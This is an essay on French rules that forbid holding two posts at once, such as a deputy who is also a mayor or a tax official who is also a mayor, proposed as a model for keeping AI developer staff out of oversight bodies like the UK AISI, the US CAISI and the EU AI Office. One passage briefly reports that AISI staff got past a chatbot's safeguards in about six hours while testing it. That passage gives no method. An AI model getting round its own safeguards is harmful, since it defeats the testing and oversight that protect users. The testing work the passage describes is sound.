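# French incompatibility rules as a model for barring AI company staff from oversight posts

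## Holding two posts at once: the terms and the AI oversight bodies

An incompatibility rule forbids a person to hold two particular posts at the same time. Someone who holds one may still win or accept the other, but must then give up one of the two. French law has many such rules. For example, a member of parliament may not also be a mayor, and a tax official may not be mayor of a commune (the smallest unit of French local government) that their tax office covers. The rule for members of parliament is one of several that restrict the *cumul des mandats*, the practice of holding several elected offices at once.

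Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. A few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. Governments have set up oversight bodies to test, regulate or advise on these models, and many of the people who know the models best work for the developers or used to. Whether the French rules offer a good pattern for these people depends first on whether they hold a company job and an oversight post at the same time or one after the other.

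Suppose an engineer works for an AI developer on Mondays and for a government testing body the rest of the week. The jobs are simultaneous, and an incompatibility rule would make the engineer choose between them. If the engineer instead resigns from the developer in June and joins the testing body in July, the jobs are successive, so there is no choice to make. This kind of movement between a regulator and the industry it oversees is called the revolving door, and most disputes about AI companies and government concern it. Secondment can look like successive jobs because the person changes offices for a year or two, but the jobs overlap because the home employer keeps the person on its staff and often goes on paying them.

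Legislators have tools besides incompatibility. The table shows how each would apply to the same imaginary official, Paul Lind, an engineer who works for an AI developer, owns shares in it, and wants to chair a public testing body whose board elects its chair.

| Rule | What it does | In Lind's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligibility | Bars a person from standing for a post at all, so that a court annuls the election if the person wins anyway | Lind may not stand while he works for the developer, and if the board elects him a court cancels the result. |
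| Incompatibility | Lets a person win or accept a post but forbids holding it together with another | Lind may stand and win, but must then resign either from the developer or from the chair. |
| Recusal | Lets a person keep the post but stay out of particular decisions in which he or she has an interest | Lind chairs the body and leaves the room when the board discusses his employer's models. |
| Divestment | Makes a person sell or give up a financial interest that conflicts with the post | Lind sells his shares in the developer before he takes the chair. |
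| Look-back rule | Keeps a new official out of matters involving a former employer for a set time | Lind has left the developer, and for his first two years as chair he takes no part in tests of its models. |
| Cooling-off period | Forbids certain jobs or contacts for a set time after a person leaves a post | Lind steps down as chair and may not work for any AI developer for a year. |
| Waiver | Gives official permission to act despite a conflict that the law would otherwise forbid | An ethics officer lets Lind work on his old company's models during those first two years, because nobody else on the staff understands them. |

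Ineligibility and incompatibility are easy to confuse. Ineligibility protects the election from candidates who might use their power over voters to win, while incompatibility protects the work done after the election. Incompatibility is less of a burden on Lind, because he can wait for the result before he gives anything up.

An incompatibility rule stops affecting Lind once he resigns from the developer. He may still own its shares, which a divestment rule would address. He may hope to go back one day, which a cooling-off period makes harder. A look-back rule keeps him away from his old colleagues' work, but only for a set period.

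### Two reasons for forbidding two posts

One reason for incompatibility rules is workload, since one person cannot do both jobs properly. Members of the European Parliament, for example, could once sit in a national parliament as well, and opponents complained that these members were often absent from one chamber because they were attending the other. A 2002 EU decision ended the practice, in most member states from the 2004 elections. Defenders had argued that members with two seats kept the two assemblies in touch. People who want industry experts inside government make much the same argument about AI.

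The other reason is that when one job exists partly to supervise, audit or judge the other, someone who does both jobs ends up checking their own work or their employer's. Most countries keep judges out of government and parliament for this reason. The conflict exists however little time the second job takes.

Often only one of the two reasons applies. An engineer at an AI developer who is also the full-time mayor of a seaside town has too much work, but neither post is a check on the other. Someone who chairs an oversight body one day a week and works for a developer the other four could probably manage the hours, but one post is meant to check the other. Each case therefore requires finding out both how much time the posts take and whether one really acts as a check on the other.

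Recusal does nothing about workload, but it can deal with the checking problem when conflicts are rare. A judge with shares in one company, for example, can skip that company's cases. But someone who works both for one of the few companies that build frontier models and for a body that tests them all would have to skip a good part of the body's work, and might still see what rival companies had handed over. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to the government after the chair of a public research funder took a post at Anthropic. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether a conflict could ever be "too significant to be managed through recusal" and require a change of role.

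### What the oversight bodies can order

One reason to bar someone from holding both posts is that they would be checking their own employer. How far this reason applies depends on what the public body does to the company. Of the three AI oversight bodies that come up most often, only the EU AI Office can compel a company to do anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with the developers.

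The British government founded AISI in November 2023. Much of its work is attacking AI models to test their safeguards. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and one team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team shares such results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. AISI's researchers do not learn how the companies train their models.

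*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that companies can stop cooperating with AISI whenever they like, because it has no legal power to make them share a model and only new legislation could change that. The paper describes how Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked the developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

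A committee of British MPs came to the same view of AISI's position two months later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes the institute as "not a regulator" and lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The gaps include the lack of any statutory power to get access to models or any power to restrict or halt their deployment.

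Ministers have not committed to closing those gaps. In early October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A few days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The accompanying measures were modest. The government undertook to look at how companies might report near misses, but left the detail for later (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister offered AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent, but did not require it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

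CAISI, a division of the US Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It too relies on companies' consent, and under President Biden the leading ones voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. By then it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, after the government fired one, a former Anthropic researcher, in April within days of the appointment.

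CAISI may also be losing some of its independence from the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more money and attention. Rules about second jobs address the centre's independence from companies, but they would not address its ties to the White House.

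The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and the Commission does this through the office. The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider (Article 91). The office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code (Article 92). The Commission can also call on a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the office's approval before they release a model.

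The checking reason plainly covers the AI Office, where an official with a second job at a developer could help decide whether that developer pays a fine. It applies less obviously to AISI and CAISI, which have no such powers. But a mild or harsh finding can help or hurt a developer even without an order behind it. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had held back from the public because of its hacking ability, and security experts widely cited AISI's findings. AISI's staff also handle rival companies' models before release, which gives them information a competitor would want.

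Rules about staff cannot fix a further weakness. A body that needs developers' agreement to test their systems has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if none of its employees has ever worked for one.

### Why oversight bodies hire from AI developers

Oversight bodies recruit from the developers mainly because the state lacks people with the right skills. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates that hiring, make exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains why it made them for AISI. The institute needed skills it could not find across government, and it was competing for people who normally start work about a week after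 applying. The Commission therefore gave AISI "class approvals", advance permission to hire a small number of people for certain kinds of role, on condition that each went through several technical and behavioural interviews. It publishes the more senior exceptions. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

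The AI Security Institute (AISI) is small. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the newspaper's total was probably low or is now out of date.

In a job advert, the AI Security Institute offers applicants the chance to work with "alumni from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, and top universities", but does not give numbers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a further post for her in September. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University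 of Oxford. These company and university jobs are all in the past, so an incompatibility rule would not affect them.

Pay makes the shortage worse. Most offers from the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to one of its adverts, and even those sums are hard to fit within the civil service pay scale. In its *Cyber Security Researcher* advert, the highest of three listed levels pays £125,000 to £135,000, of which only £68,770 is base salary and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". Many of the institute's staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, The New York Times reported.

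Conflict-of-interest rules add to what people give up when they join an oversight body. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth called selling "expensive" but right. Not everyone an oversight body wants to hire would do the same, and a body that cannot match the companies' salaries has little to offer them in return.

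Short contracts also keep staff moving between AISI and AI developers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department, was asked in 2024 about civil servants hired without open competition. Its *Response* attributes many of the appointments to technical staff at the institute, some of them on short terms. Someone on a fixed-term contract has to think about the next employer while still testing models, and the developers are obvious candidates. AISI also takes people on secondment. If the lender is a university, the concern about staff checking their own employer hardly arises. If it is an AI developer, the person holds both posts at once, and an incompatibility rule would apply directly.

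## The French law that stops members of parliament from being mayors

The French ban on being both a member of parliament and a mayor is mainly about workload. It also covers the heads of départements and regions, the two levels of local government above the commune. Mayors and members of parliament do not supervise one another, so the rule does little to stop people from checking their own work. The rule is relevant to AI oversight bodies because of how it works. French lawmakers tightened weaker limits for almost thirty years, and the 2014 version specifies which of the two posts a person loses, when, and who takes over.

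### From no limit to a ban

The constitution barred deputies (members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house) and senators from serving in the government, but before 1985 they could hold any number of local offices. In *Vers la fin du cumul des mandats*, the legal scholar Lamouroux (2014) links the first limit to decentralisation, which had given local authorities more to do. A law of 30 December 1985 allowed a member of parliament only one post from a list. The list included seats on regional and departmental councils, the office of mayor in communes of 20,000 people or more, and the office of *adjoint*, a mayor's deputy, in communes of 100,000 or more. In April 2000 a second law revised the list and added seats on the municipal councils of communes with more than 3,500 inhabitants.

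Both laws still allowed a deputy to be a mayor (a *député-maire*). They let deputies keep one local post, and politicians given that choice usually stay mayor. The lists of restricted posts also left out the groups of communes that run shared services, so a *député-maire* could preside over one of those as well.

In 2012 a commission led by the former prime minister Lionel Jospin found that 476 of 577 deputies (82%) and 267 of 348 senators (77%) held other elected posts. Those totals include people who only sat on a local council. A smaller number, 340 deputies (59%), held a local executive post such as mayor, deputy mayor or council vice-president. Of these, 261 were mayors or presidents of a departmental or regional council.

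The commission proposed that members of parliament hold no other office beyond an ordinary council seat, and the new government introduced a bill. The Senate resisted at every stage. Its law committee accepted only the rules on pay, and a joint committee of the two houses failed to agree. The Assemblée nationale then passed the text alone on 22 January 2014, as the constitution allows when an absolute majority of deputies votes in favour. It became organic law 2014-125 on 14 February 2014. An organic law fills in the details of the constitution, and the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council) must review it before it takes effect.

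The ban applied to each house only from its first election after 31 March 2017, in June 2017 for deputies and September for senators. Lamouroux gives two reasons for the delay. Deputies elected in 2012 would have resented a rule change halfway through their term, and the Council might have struck the law down for undermining legal certainty. A companion law extended the ban to French members of the European Parliament from 2019.

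### The list of forbidden offices

Two articles of the electoral code now limit the local offices a member of parliament may hold. LO 141, which comes from the 1985 law, covers ordinary council seats. LO 141-1, which dates from 2014, covers mayors and others who run local authorities.

| | LO 141 | LO 141-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local posts covered | Seats on regional and departmental councils, and on municipal councils in communes of 1,000 people or more | Mayors and *adjoints*; presidents and vice-presidents of local authorities |
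| How many a member of parliament may hold | One | None |
| What the person must give up | One of the posts held before the latest election | The older of the two clashing posts |
| If the person does nothing for 30 days | The oldest post ends automatically | The older post ends automatically |
| Pay until the clash ends | The parliamentary allowance and one other | The parliamentary allowance only |

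The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi organique interdisant le cumul de fonctions exécutives locales* (2014) sets out LO 141-1 as thirteen numbered entries. The first covers mayors and *adjoints* in communes of any size. The next four cover presidents and vice-presidents of groups of communes, departmental councils, regional councils and the joint bodies that local authorities set up to run shared services. Most of the rest deal with Corsica and the overseas territories. Offices not on the list are allowed, so a deputy may sit on a regional council, the council of a village of 800 people and the council of a group of communes at the same time.

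A closed list tells people in advance which offices are barred, but it can miss some. The drafters forgot the vice-president of the Corsican assembly, and the Council had to read that office into the text because the law must treat equivalent offices equally. The twelfth entry refers to "any other" local authority created by law. The Council confined it to authorities that already existed, because otherwise an ordinary law could have extended a list that only an organic law may change. According to Lamouroux, that left the entry covering only the new metropolis of Lyon. A list of AI oversight bodies would also date quickly, as the US testing centre has already had three names.

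The 2014 law also covers officials who do an executive's work under a lesser title. A mayor can delegate a portfolio, such as finance or transport, to an ordinary councillor. Article 9 bars councillors who sit in parliament from receiving or keeping one, except for tasks that a municipality performs on behalf of the state. Another new article, LO 147-1, bars members of parliament from being president or vice-president of social housing bodies and various local public boards. Separate provisions govern members of parliament who run companies.

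### Losing the older post

Paragraph II of article LO 151 sets out how a deputy must resolve an incompatibility, although some French documents, including a 2024 parliamentary report, place the rule in LO 151-1. A deputy who wins one of the forbidden offices has thirty days from the day of the official result to resign from whichever post they held first. If someone challenges the election in court, the thirty days begin only when a judgment confirming the result becomes final. If the deputy won both posts on the same day, they must give up the one from the constituency with fewer inhabitants. A deputy who misses the deadline automatically loses the post they should have resigned.

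A mayor who enters parliament must resign as mayor, and a deputy who becomes mayor must leave parliament. Until they give up the older post, they receive only the parliamentary allowance, so they have no financial reason to delay.

Before 2011, a member of parliament who won a local post could choose which position to keep. Someone who entered parliament with too many local posts had to give one up within thirty days or lose the parliamentary seat. An organic law of April 2011 put both situations on the same timetable and made the oldest local post lapse by default, but still let politicians choose. The government's 2013 bill did too, but the law committee of the Assemblée nationale removed that choice.

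One reason was consistency with the electoral code, which already required local politicians who exceeded their own limit of two posts to resign from one they had held before the latest election. In 2013, the Assemblée nationale published an amendment to the new rule whose stated purpose was to align it with that requirement.

The other reason for the rule was a campaign tactic. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique visant à renforcer l’ancrage territorial* (Alfandari, 2024) quotes the political scientist Guillaume Marrel on "locomotives", well-known politicians who head a list to attract votes and resign once it has won. When deputies could choose which office to keep, they could lend their names to a municipal campaign without risk. Now a deputy who becomes mayor loses the seat in parliament, so deputies have to choose before the election.

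Politicians can still influence which posts they keep. French voters elect a municipal council, which then elects the mayor. A deputy can therefore head a winning list, let a colleague become mayor, and keep an ordinary council seat under LO 141. The order of the two elections can also matter. A government answer to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, deals with Jacques Bompard, a deputy who became mayor again on 25 July 2017. His re-election as mayor made his parliamentary seat the older post, so he had to give it up.

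Lamouroux notes that under the 2014 rule people can lose an elected post without having said they wanted to leave it. Opponents of the companion law argued that this amounted to an automatic punishment, which the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man forbids. The Council answered that ending an incompatibility is not a punishment. That answer is easier to give when both posts are public and created by law. If the older post is a job at an AI developer, ending it automatically would mean cancelling a private contract.

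### The substitute who takes the seat

Every candidate for the Assemblée nationale stands with a substitute named on the same ballot. Before 2014, a deputy's resignation over an incompatibility generally led to a by-election. The 2014 law gives the seat to the substitute instead. A senator elected from a party list is replaced by the next person on it.

Lamouroux attributes the change to the loss of free choice, which would force more deputies to leave and so lead to more by-elections. Governments tend to do badly in by-elections, and a run of defeats can wear down a majority. By-elections are still held in some cases, such as when a court annuls the original result.

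The mechanism often works quickly. According to the Assemblée nationale, a substitute took over a seat in the Nord département on 20 April 2026 after the deputy resigned for incompatibility, and another substitute replaced a deputy for the same reason two days later. The records do not include the deputies' other posts, but both replacements came about a month after the municipal elections of March 2026.

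A substitute who holds a local executive office must also give it up on entering parliament. More than 20 substitutes became deputies under Michel Barnier's government, and most of them gave up local executive posts to sit for only 91 days, according to a 2025 bill on the Assemblée nationale website. The bill proposed fairer terms for substitutes without changing the ban.

### A deputy who lost his seat without noticing

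Harold Huwart narrowly won a seat in the Assemblée nationale in 2024, for a constituency in Eure-et-Loir, south-west of Paris. In March 2026 he became mayor of Nogent-le-Rotrou again, by a wide margin. The events that followed show every part of the mechanism at work. Januel (2026) describes them first-hand in *Comment j’ai fait démissionner un député*, because his questions as a journalist prompted them.

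A legal challenge to the municipal election kept Huwart's thirty days from starting, so he could be both deputy and mayor while he waited for the courts. On 26 June he also became a vice-president of the Centre-Val de Loire regional council, without a portfolio. That office is on the list, and this time no court case delayed the deadline, so he had until 26 July to resign from the older post, his seat in parliament.

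Nobody acted when the date passed. The prefecture, the state's local office that checks the legality of local decisions, had let the region's decision through. Januel came across the vice-presidency by chance and reached Huwart by telephone on 3 September. Huwart told him that a vice-president without a portfolio could stay in parliament. That afternoon he called back and said instead that he would become vice-president only once the courts had settled the municipal dispute. But the region's decision had made him vice-president immediately and postponed only the portfolio. On 10 September the official gazette announced that he had lost his seat, and the Assemblée nationale treated his substitute as the deputy from 26 July.

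The substitute, Eric Gérard, was mayor of La Loupe and a vice-president of the departmental council. He did not want to sit in parliament, and he had been a deputy for over six weeks without knowing it. The prefecture decided that his own deadline had expired on 27 August and removed him as departmental councillor and mayor. Gérard considered resigning altogether, then reluctantly accepted being a deputy.

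Januel blames the complexity of the electoral code and the decline of legality checks. The law fixed the date on which Huwart automatically lost his seat, but someone still had to notice. An oversight body with a similar rule would need a public record of its staff's other posts and someone assigned to check it.

The exception for court challenges can last for months. Eric Ciotti, another deputy who became a mayor in March 2026, is using it too. On 29 September a court in Lyon annulled the municipal elections in Vénissieux and Vaulx-en-Velin, which two deputies, Idir Boumertit and Abdelkader Lahmar, had won by 25 and 104 votes. The irregularities were on rival lists. Both men announced appeals to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The parliamentary television channel LCP expects a decision to take several months (*Municipales annulées par la justice*, 2026). The Assemblée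 nationale will stop sitting at the end of February 2027 because of the presidential election, so they may hold both posts for nearly all the working time left. The exception is reasonable, since no one should have to give up a seat for an office that a court may take away, but in practice it lets people hold both posts for longest where the result is most in doubt.

### The three aims and the Constitutional Council

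Alfandari's report lists three aims of the 2014 law. The first was to bring new people into politics, including more women, and to break the hold of career politicians with several posts. The second was to let members of parliament work full-time, after a 2008 constitutional reform had given parliament more power and decentralisation had given local executives more work. The third was to prevent conflicts of interest between local and national office.

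The Council relied mainly on the second aim when it approved the list of forbidden offices. The Conseil constitutionnel's *N° 2014-689 DC* (2014) holds that lawmakers were free to tighten the limits on combining elected offices, since they judged that people who held these posts together could not do them satisfactorily. The Council did not ask for proof, and Lamouroux describes this as light review in a field that the judges regard as a matter for politicians.

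The Council applies a stricter test when a law forbids an elected person to hold a job or professional position. The restriction must be necessary to protect voters' freedom of choice, or the independence of the elected person or the courts, against the risk of confusion or conflicts of interest. The Council found that Articles 3 to 5 of the 2014 law, which dealt with local boards and semi-public companies, passed this test because they did not clearly go further than necessary.

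These two standards match the two reasons for incompatibility rules, workload and checking. A ban on working for an AI developer while testing its models would rest on checking. French judges expect lawmakers who rely on that reason to show that the two positions conflict, so a ban on all outside jobs would be harder to defend than a ban on working for the developers.

The Council struck down only one provision, on by-elections for senators. The constitution requires both houses to pass the same text of any law that relates specifically to the Senate, and they had not done so.

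### What changed after 2017

Much of the evidence on the ban's effects comes from a report by Alfandari, a deputy who wanted to loosen it. The report gives counts and survey figures from before and after the reform. None of these figures has a comparison group, so they show what changed but not whether the ban caused it.

The law forced more than 38% of the deputies elected in 2017 to give up a local executive post. The report cites Marrel's count of 300 posts given up, 107 by returning deputies and 193 by new ones. This is good evidence that politicians obeyed the rule, but whether it improved anything is harder to establish.

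It is harder to judge whether the ban brought new people into politics. In 2017, 72% of deputies were newcomers, and the share of women rose from 27% to 39%. But Emmanuel Macron's new party also swept the election that year, and Alfandari attributes much of the change to that. In 2022 the share of women slipped to 37%. Outgoing members of parliament, rather than new people, took over many of the local posts that others had vacated. Alfandari told the law committee that no statistical analysis supports the claim that the ban renewed political life.

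The report also finds no clear effect on deputies' work. Alfandari says the effect is hard to assess because other rules changed too, including compulsory attendance in committee, with penalties for absence, and limits on voting by proxy. He also suggests that some deputies may have replaced their local posts with private work, which the law still allows within limits, but he gives no figures. In 2019, 48% of deputies and 70% of senators still held an ordinary council seat.

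The report puts most weight on trust. Surveys by Cevipof, a political research centre at Sciences Po in Paris, found that 41% of citizens trusted members of parliament in January 2014 and 36% in February 2023. The figure for mayors was 57%. The ban did not restore trust, but the surveys give little reason to think it caused the fall. The first came three years before the ban took effect, and much else happened in French politics over the nine years. The high score for mayors does not show that deputies would become more popular by being mayors too, since six in ten citizens did not say they trusted deputies even when most of them held a local executive post.

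Resignation counts can also overstate the effect of the 2014 ban. Alfandari counts 35 deputies, about 6% of the house, who left between 2017 and 2022 over an incompatibility, and regrets the loss of their experience. But the count covers four articles of the electoral code, two of which concern deputies who move to the Senate or the European Parliament and are unrelated to the ban. Such moves can add many departures to the count. LCP's *Sénatoriales : voici les huit nouveaux députés, ex-suppléants* (2026) reports that eight deputies moved to the Senate in a single election in September 2026.

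### The case for loosening the ban

Critics say the ban cut deputies off from the places they represent. Alfandari argues that someone who has to apply a law in a town hall learns where it fails. Local office also gives deputies standing with the prefect and other elected officials. The constitutional lawyer Jean-Philippe Derosier told Alfandari that deputies with strong local roots are more independent of the government because they do not owe their seats only to a party label. Critics also object that ministers may still be mayors, even though they have at least as much to do as deputies. The Jospin commission had proposed barring ministers too.

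The first serious attempt to loosen the ban was a bill by the centrist senator Hervé Marseille, which the Senate passed in October 2021. It would have let members of parliament be mayors of communes of up to 10,000 people. The Assemblée nationale rejected the bill, mainly because of that provision. Alfandari himself thought the provision was a mistake, since mayors of small communes have few staff and few *adjoints* and are sometimes more exposed than mayors of cities.

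His own bill, from the centre-right Horizons group, was narrower. It kept the ban on mayors and presidents but would have allowed members of parliament to be *adjoints* or vice-presidents. The law committee rejected it on 6 March 2024. Some members opposed any softening, while others complained that it did not go far enough. One amendment proposed lengthening the thirty days to ninety, to ease the handover at the top of local authorities. As published by the Assemblée nationale, the amendment changed paragraph I of LO 151, which governs ordinary council seats, although its sponsors were worried about mayors, who come under paragraph II.

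Defenders of the ban rely on the workload argument. Christophe Borgel, who steered the 2014 law through the Assemblée nationale, told Alfandari that its supporters considered parliament's work important and absorbing enough to need members' full attention. When the bill to bring back double posts reached the floor, Carlos Martens Bilongo objected that the 577 deputies included only 8 manual workers and 26 office or service employees. The Assemblée nationale's *Troisième séance du jeudi 14 mars 2024* (2024) records him calling the change counter-productive. His objection relates to the ban's aim of renewal, because each person with two posts takes a place that someone else could have filled.

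The next bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Rétablir un cumul des mandats pour les députés et sénateurs* (2025), filed on 23 January, returned to the Senate's idea. It would allow mayors of communes of 10,000 people or fewer, and all *adjoints* (deputy mayors), to sit in parliament. Later that year, another amendment on the Assemblée nationale website called the ban counter-productive and cited a survey in which 69% of citizens trusted mayors.

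The ban was still in force at the end of September 2026. Huwart and Gérard both preferred their local posts, which Januel sees as a sign that a seat in parliament is less attractive than it used to be because the work is more demanding, the pay is lower, and deputies are far less sure of keeping their seats. Oversight bodies that make people choose between their posts and jobs at AI developers would have a similar problem, since the developers can offer far more money.

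## The French rule that stops tax officials from being mayors

A French tax official may not be mayor of a commune that his or her office covers, because finance staff check how a mayor spends public money and help decide how much tax the mayor's voters pay. This makes the rule a closer model for barring AI company staff from oversight posts than the ban on members of parliament being mayors, which is mostly about workload.

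The rule is article L2122-5 of the local government code. It covers only certain jobs, offices and places, and lawmakers have narrowed it twice since 1884.

### Which jobs, offices and communes

The article bars staff from being mayor or *adjoint* (deputy mayor) if their administration deals with communal accounts, or with assessing, collecting or checking any kind of tax. The area where an official is barred grows with rank, as the French text in French Business Law's *Article L2122-5 of the French General Code of Local Authorities* shows.

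| Official | Communes where the official may not be mayor or *adjoint* |
|---|---|
| Staff who deal with communal accounts or taxes | Those that the official's own office covers, within the département where he or she is posted |
| Senior Treasury accountants and heads of a département's finance or tax services | Every commune in the département |
| Regional directors of public finance and heads of regional finance or tax services | Every commune in the region or regions |

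The English version on the same page misleadingly translates *service d'affectation*, the office where a person works, as "department", so the ban on junior staff seems to cover a whole département.

Suppose Claire Vidal inspects tax returns in an office that covers forty communes. She may not be mayor of any of them, but she may be mayor of a neighbouring commune covered by another office. If she later becomes head of the tax service for the whole département, she can no longer be mayor anywhere in it. The wider ban makes sense because she would have authority over the staff of every local office.

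Vidal may sit as an ordinary councillor even in a commune that her office covers, but she may not run the commune, "even temporarily". She therefore could not be the councillor who stands in for an absent mayor when no *adjoint* is available. She probably could not take on a portfolio such as transport either. A neighbouring article, which reserves the offices of mayor and *adjoint* for French nationals, also bars others from exercising them temporarily. The *Circulaire relative à l'élection des exécutifs locaux des conseils municipaux et communautaires* (2026), from the Ministère de l'aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation, interprets that bar as covering both standing in for the mayor and accepting delegated powers.

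French law is stricter with the accountant who handles a commune's money, and so checks its mayor, than with a tax inspector. The accountant is ineligible for election there, even to an ordinary council seat. According to *Exercice d'un mandat électif par un agent public* (2026), a note from the local mayors' association AMF 29, the bar lasts for six months after the accountant leaves the post, unless he or she has retired by election day.

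### One person orders the spending and another pays

Ministers publish answers to written questions from members of parliament. These answers do not bind the courts, but they are the clearest statements of why the rule exists. In 1989 the deputy Bruno Durieux, in *Question écrite n° 12791*, called the rule anachronistic and perhaps unfair to the many people who work for the tax authorities. The interior ministry replied that the rule was meant to keep the officials who order public spending separate from the accountants who pay, and to keep finance staff neutral.

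The separation means that no single person can spend a commune's money. Under *Décret n° 2012-1246 du 7 novembre 2012* (2012), an authorising officer (*ordonnateur*) commits the commune to a purchase, certifies that the supplier has delivered, works out the sum owed and signs an order to pay. This officer is the mayor. According to *Organisation de la Cour des comptes* (2020), only the mayor has this power, because ordering spending on a public service is an act of executive authority.

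A public accountant (*comptable public*), whom the budget minister normally appoints, then decides whether to pay. Only the accountant may handle the money and keep the accounts. The accountant checks that the signatory had the power to sign, that the expense comes under the right budget heading and that enough money is left there. The accountant also checks the certificate of delivery, the arithmetic, the supporting documents and whether the debt is too old to claim. If something is wrong, the accountant suspends the payment and tells the authorising officer, who in a commune is the mayor. The officer can correct the file or order the accountant in writing to pay, though the local government code can add its own provisions for communes.

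If the mayor were also the accountant, all these checks would be pointless. But this explains only a small part of article L2122-5, because a tax inspector who examines restaurants' accounts has no part in paying the town's bills. The ban on such officials depends on the second purpose, neutrality. The ministry did not explain what it meant by this, but an inspector who is also mayor could go easy on supporters, look up opponents' tax files, or overvalue local property because the commune gets part of its revenue from taxing it.

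The ministry added that both purposes mattered more after a law of 2 March 1982 ended the state's supervision of local authorities, including their finances. With less state control, more depended on the officials who dealt with the commune's money and taxes.

#### From 1822 to the 2012 decree

The separation is much older than the current text. In *Question écrite n° 117683* (2007), the deputy Jean-Marie Sermier traced it to an ordinance of 14 September 1822 on public spending, which Camus (2022) describes as a framework that later reforms strengthened. The text in force when Sermier wrote was article 20 of a decree of 29 December 1962. He reported complaints that the system slowed the administration down and said France was one of the few European countries to have it, but he thought it worked very well.

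The rule is now in article 9 of the 2012 decree, which states that the functions of authorising officer and public accountant are incompatible. The article also bars an authorising officer's spouse or civil partner from being the accountant of the body where the officer works. A mayor's wife who is a public accountant can work for other communes but not for his.

The extension to couples does not mention unmarried partners, parents or children. It also does not apply to the tax officials in article L2122-5. Préfecture de l'Aude's *Les incompatibilités* (2021) points out that their incompatibility is strictly personal. A tax inspector's husband may therefore be mayor of a commune that her office covers.

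Accountants used to be personally liable for mistakes in their checks, and could have to repay money themselves. Sermier thought this liability was part of what made them such good checkers. An ordinance of 23 March 2022 replaced it with a single liability regime for authorising officers and accountants. Slides from the Direction générale des Finances publiques (2022), the public finance directorate, list keeping and strengthening the separation between the two roles among the reform's principles. Accountants now have less to lose personally from a bad payment, so their independence from the mayor matters more.

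#### The 1791 Constitution

France's first written constitution already required tax receivers to choose between their post and a seat in the national legislature. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Constitution de 1791* reproduces the clause, article 4 of the section on electing representatives. Any citizen with full voting rights could win a seat, whatever his profession, but collectors and receivers of direct taxes, and staff who collected indirect taxes, were "obligés d'opter" (obliged to choose).

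The clause is an early incompatibility rule, but it is a weaker precedent for separating authorising officers from accountants. The list begins with ministers and other agents whom the executive could dismiss at will, which suggests that the drafters mainly wanted to keep the king's servants out of the legislature. Municipal officers also had to choose between their post and a seat, so the rule treated mayors and tax receivers alike.

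When the assembly debated a draft, the deputy Malouet objected that it would shut out administrators who would be extremely useful there. In the 1980s, critics of the ban on tax officials serving as mayors made much the same complaint.

### How the 1990 law narrowed the ban

The ban on finance staff as mayors dates from the municipal law of 5 April 1884. An ordinance of 1959 limited it to the département where the official worked, but it still covered nearly everyone in the finance administrations, whatever their rank or duties. The main exception was people who ran tobacco shops.

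The courts applied this wording as broadly as it was written. In *Question écrite n° 8183* (1989), the deputy Alain Brune asked about staff of the mortgage registry and of the *cadastre*, the register of land and buildings used for property tax. He argued that their jobs had little bearing on a mayor's work. The interior ministry listed four Conseil d'État rulings between 1960 and 1972 against *cadastre* staff (an ordinary agent, two surveyors and a central inspector). No court had ruled on the mortgage registry, but the ministry concluded that its staff could not be mayors either, because they too belonged to the financial services.

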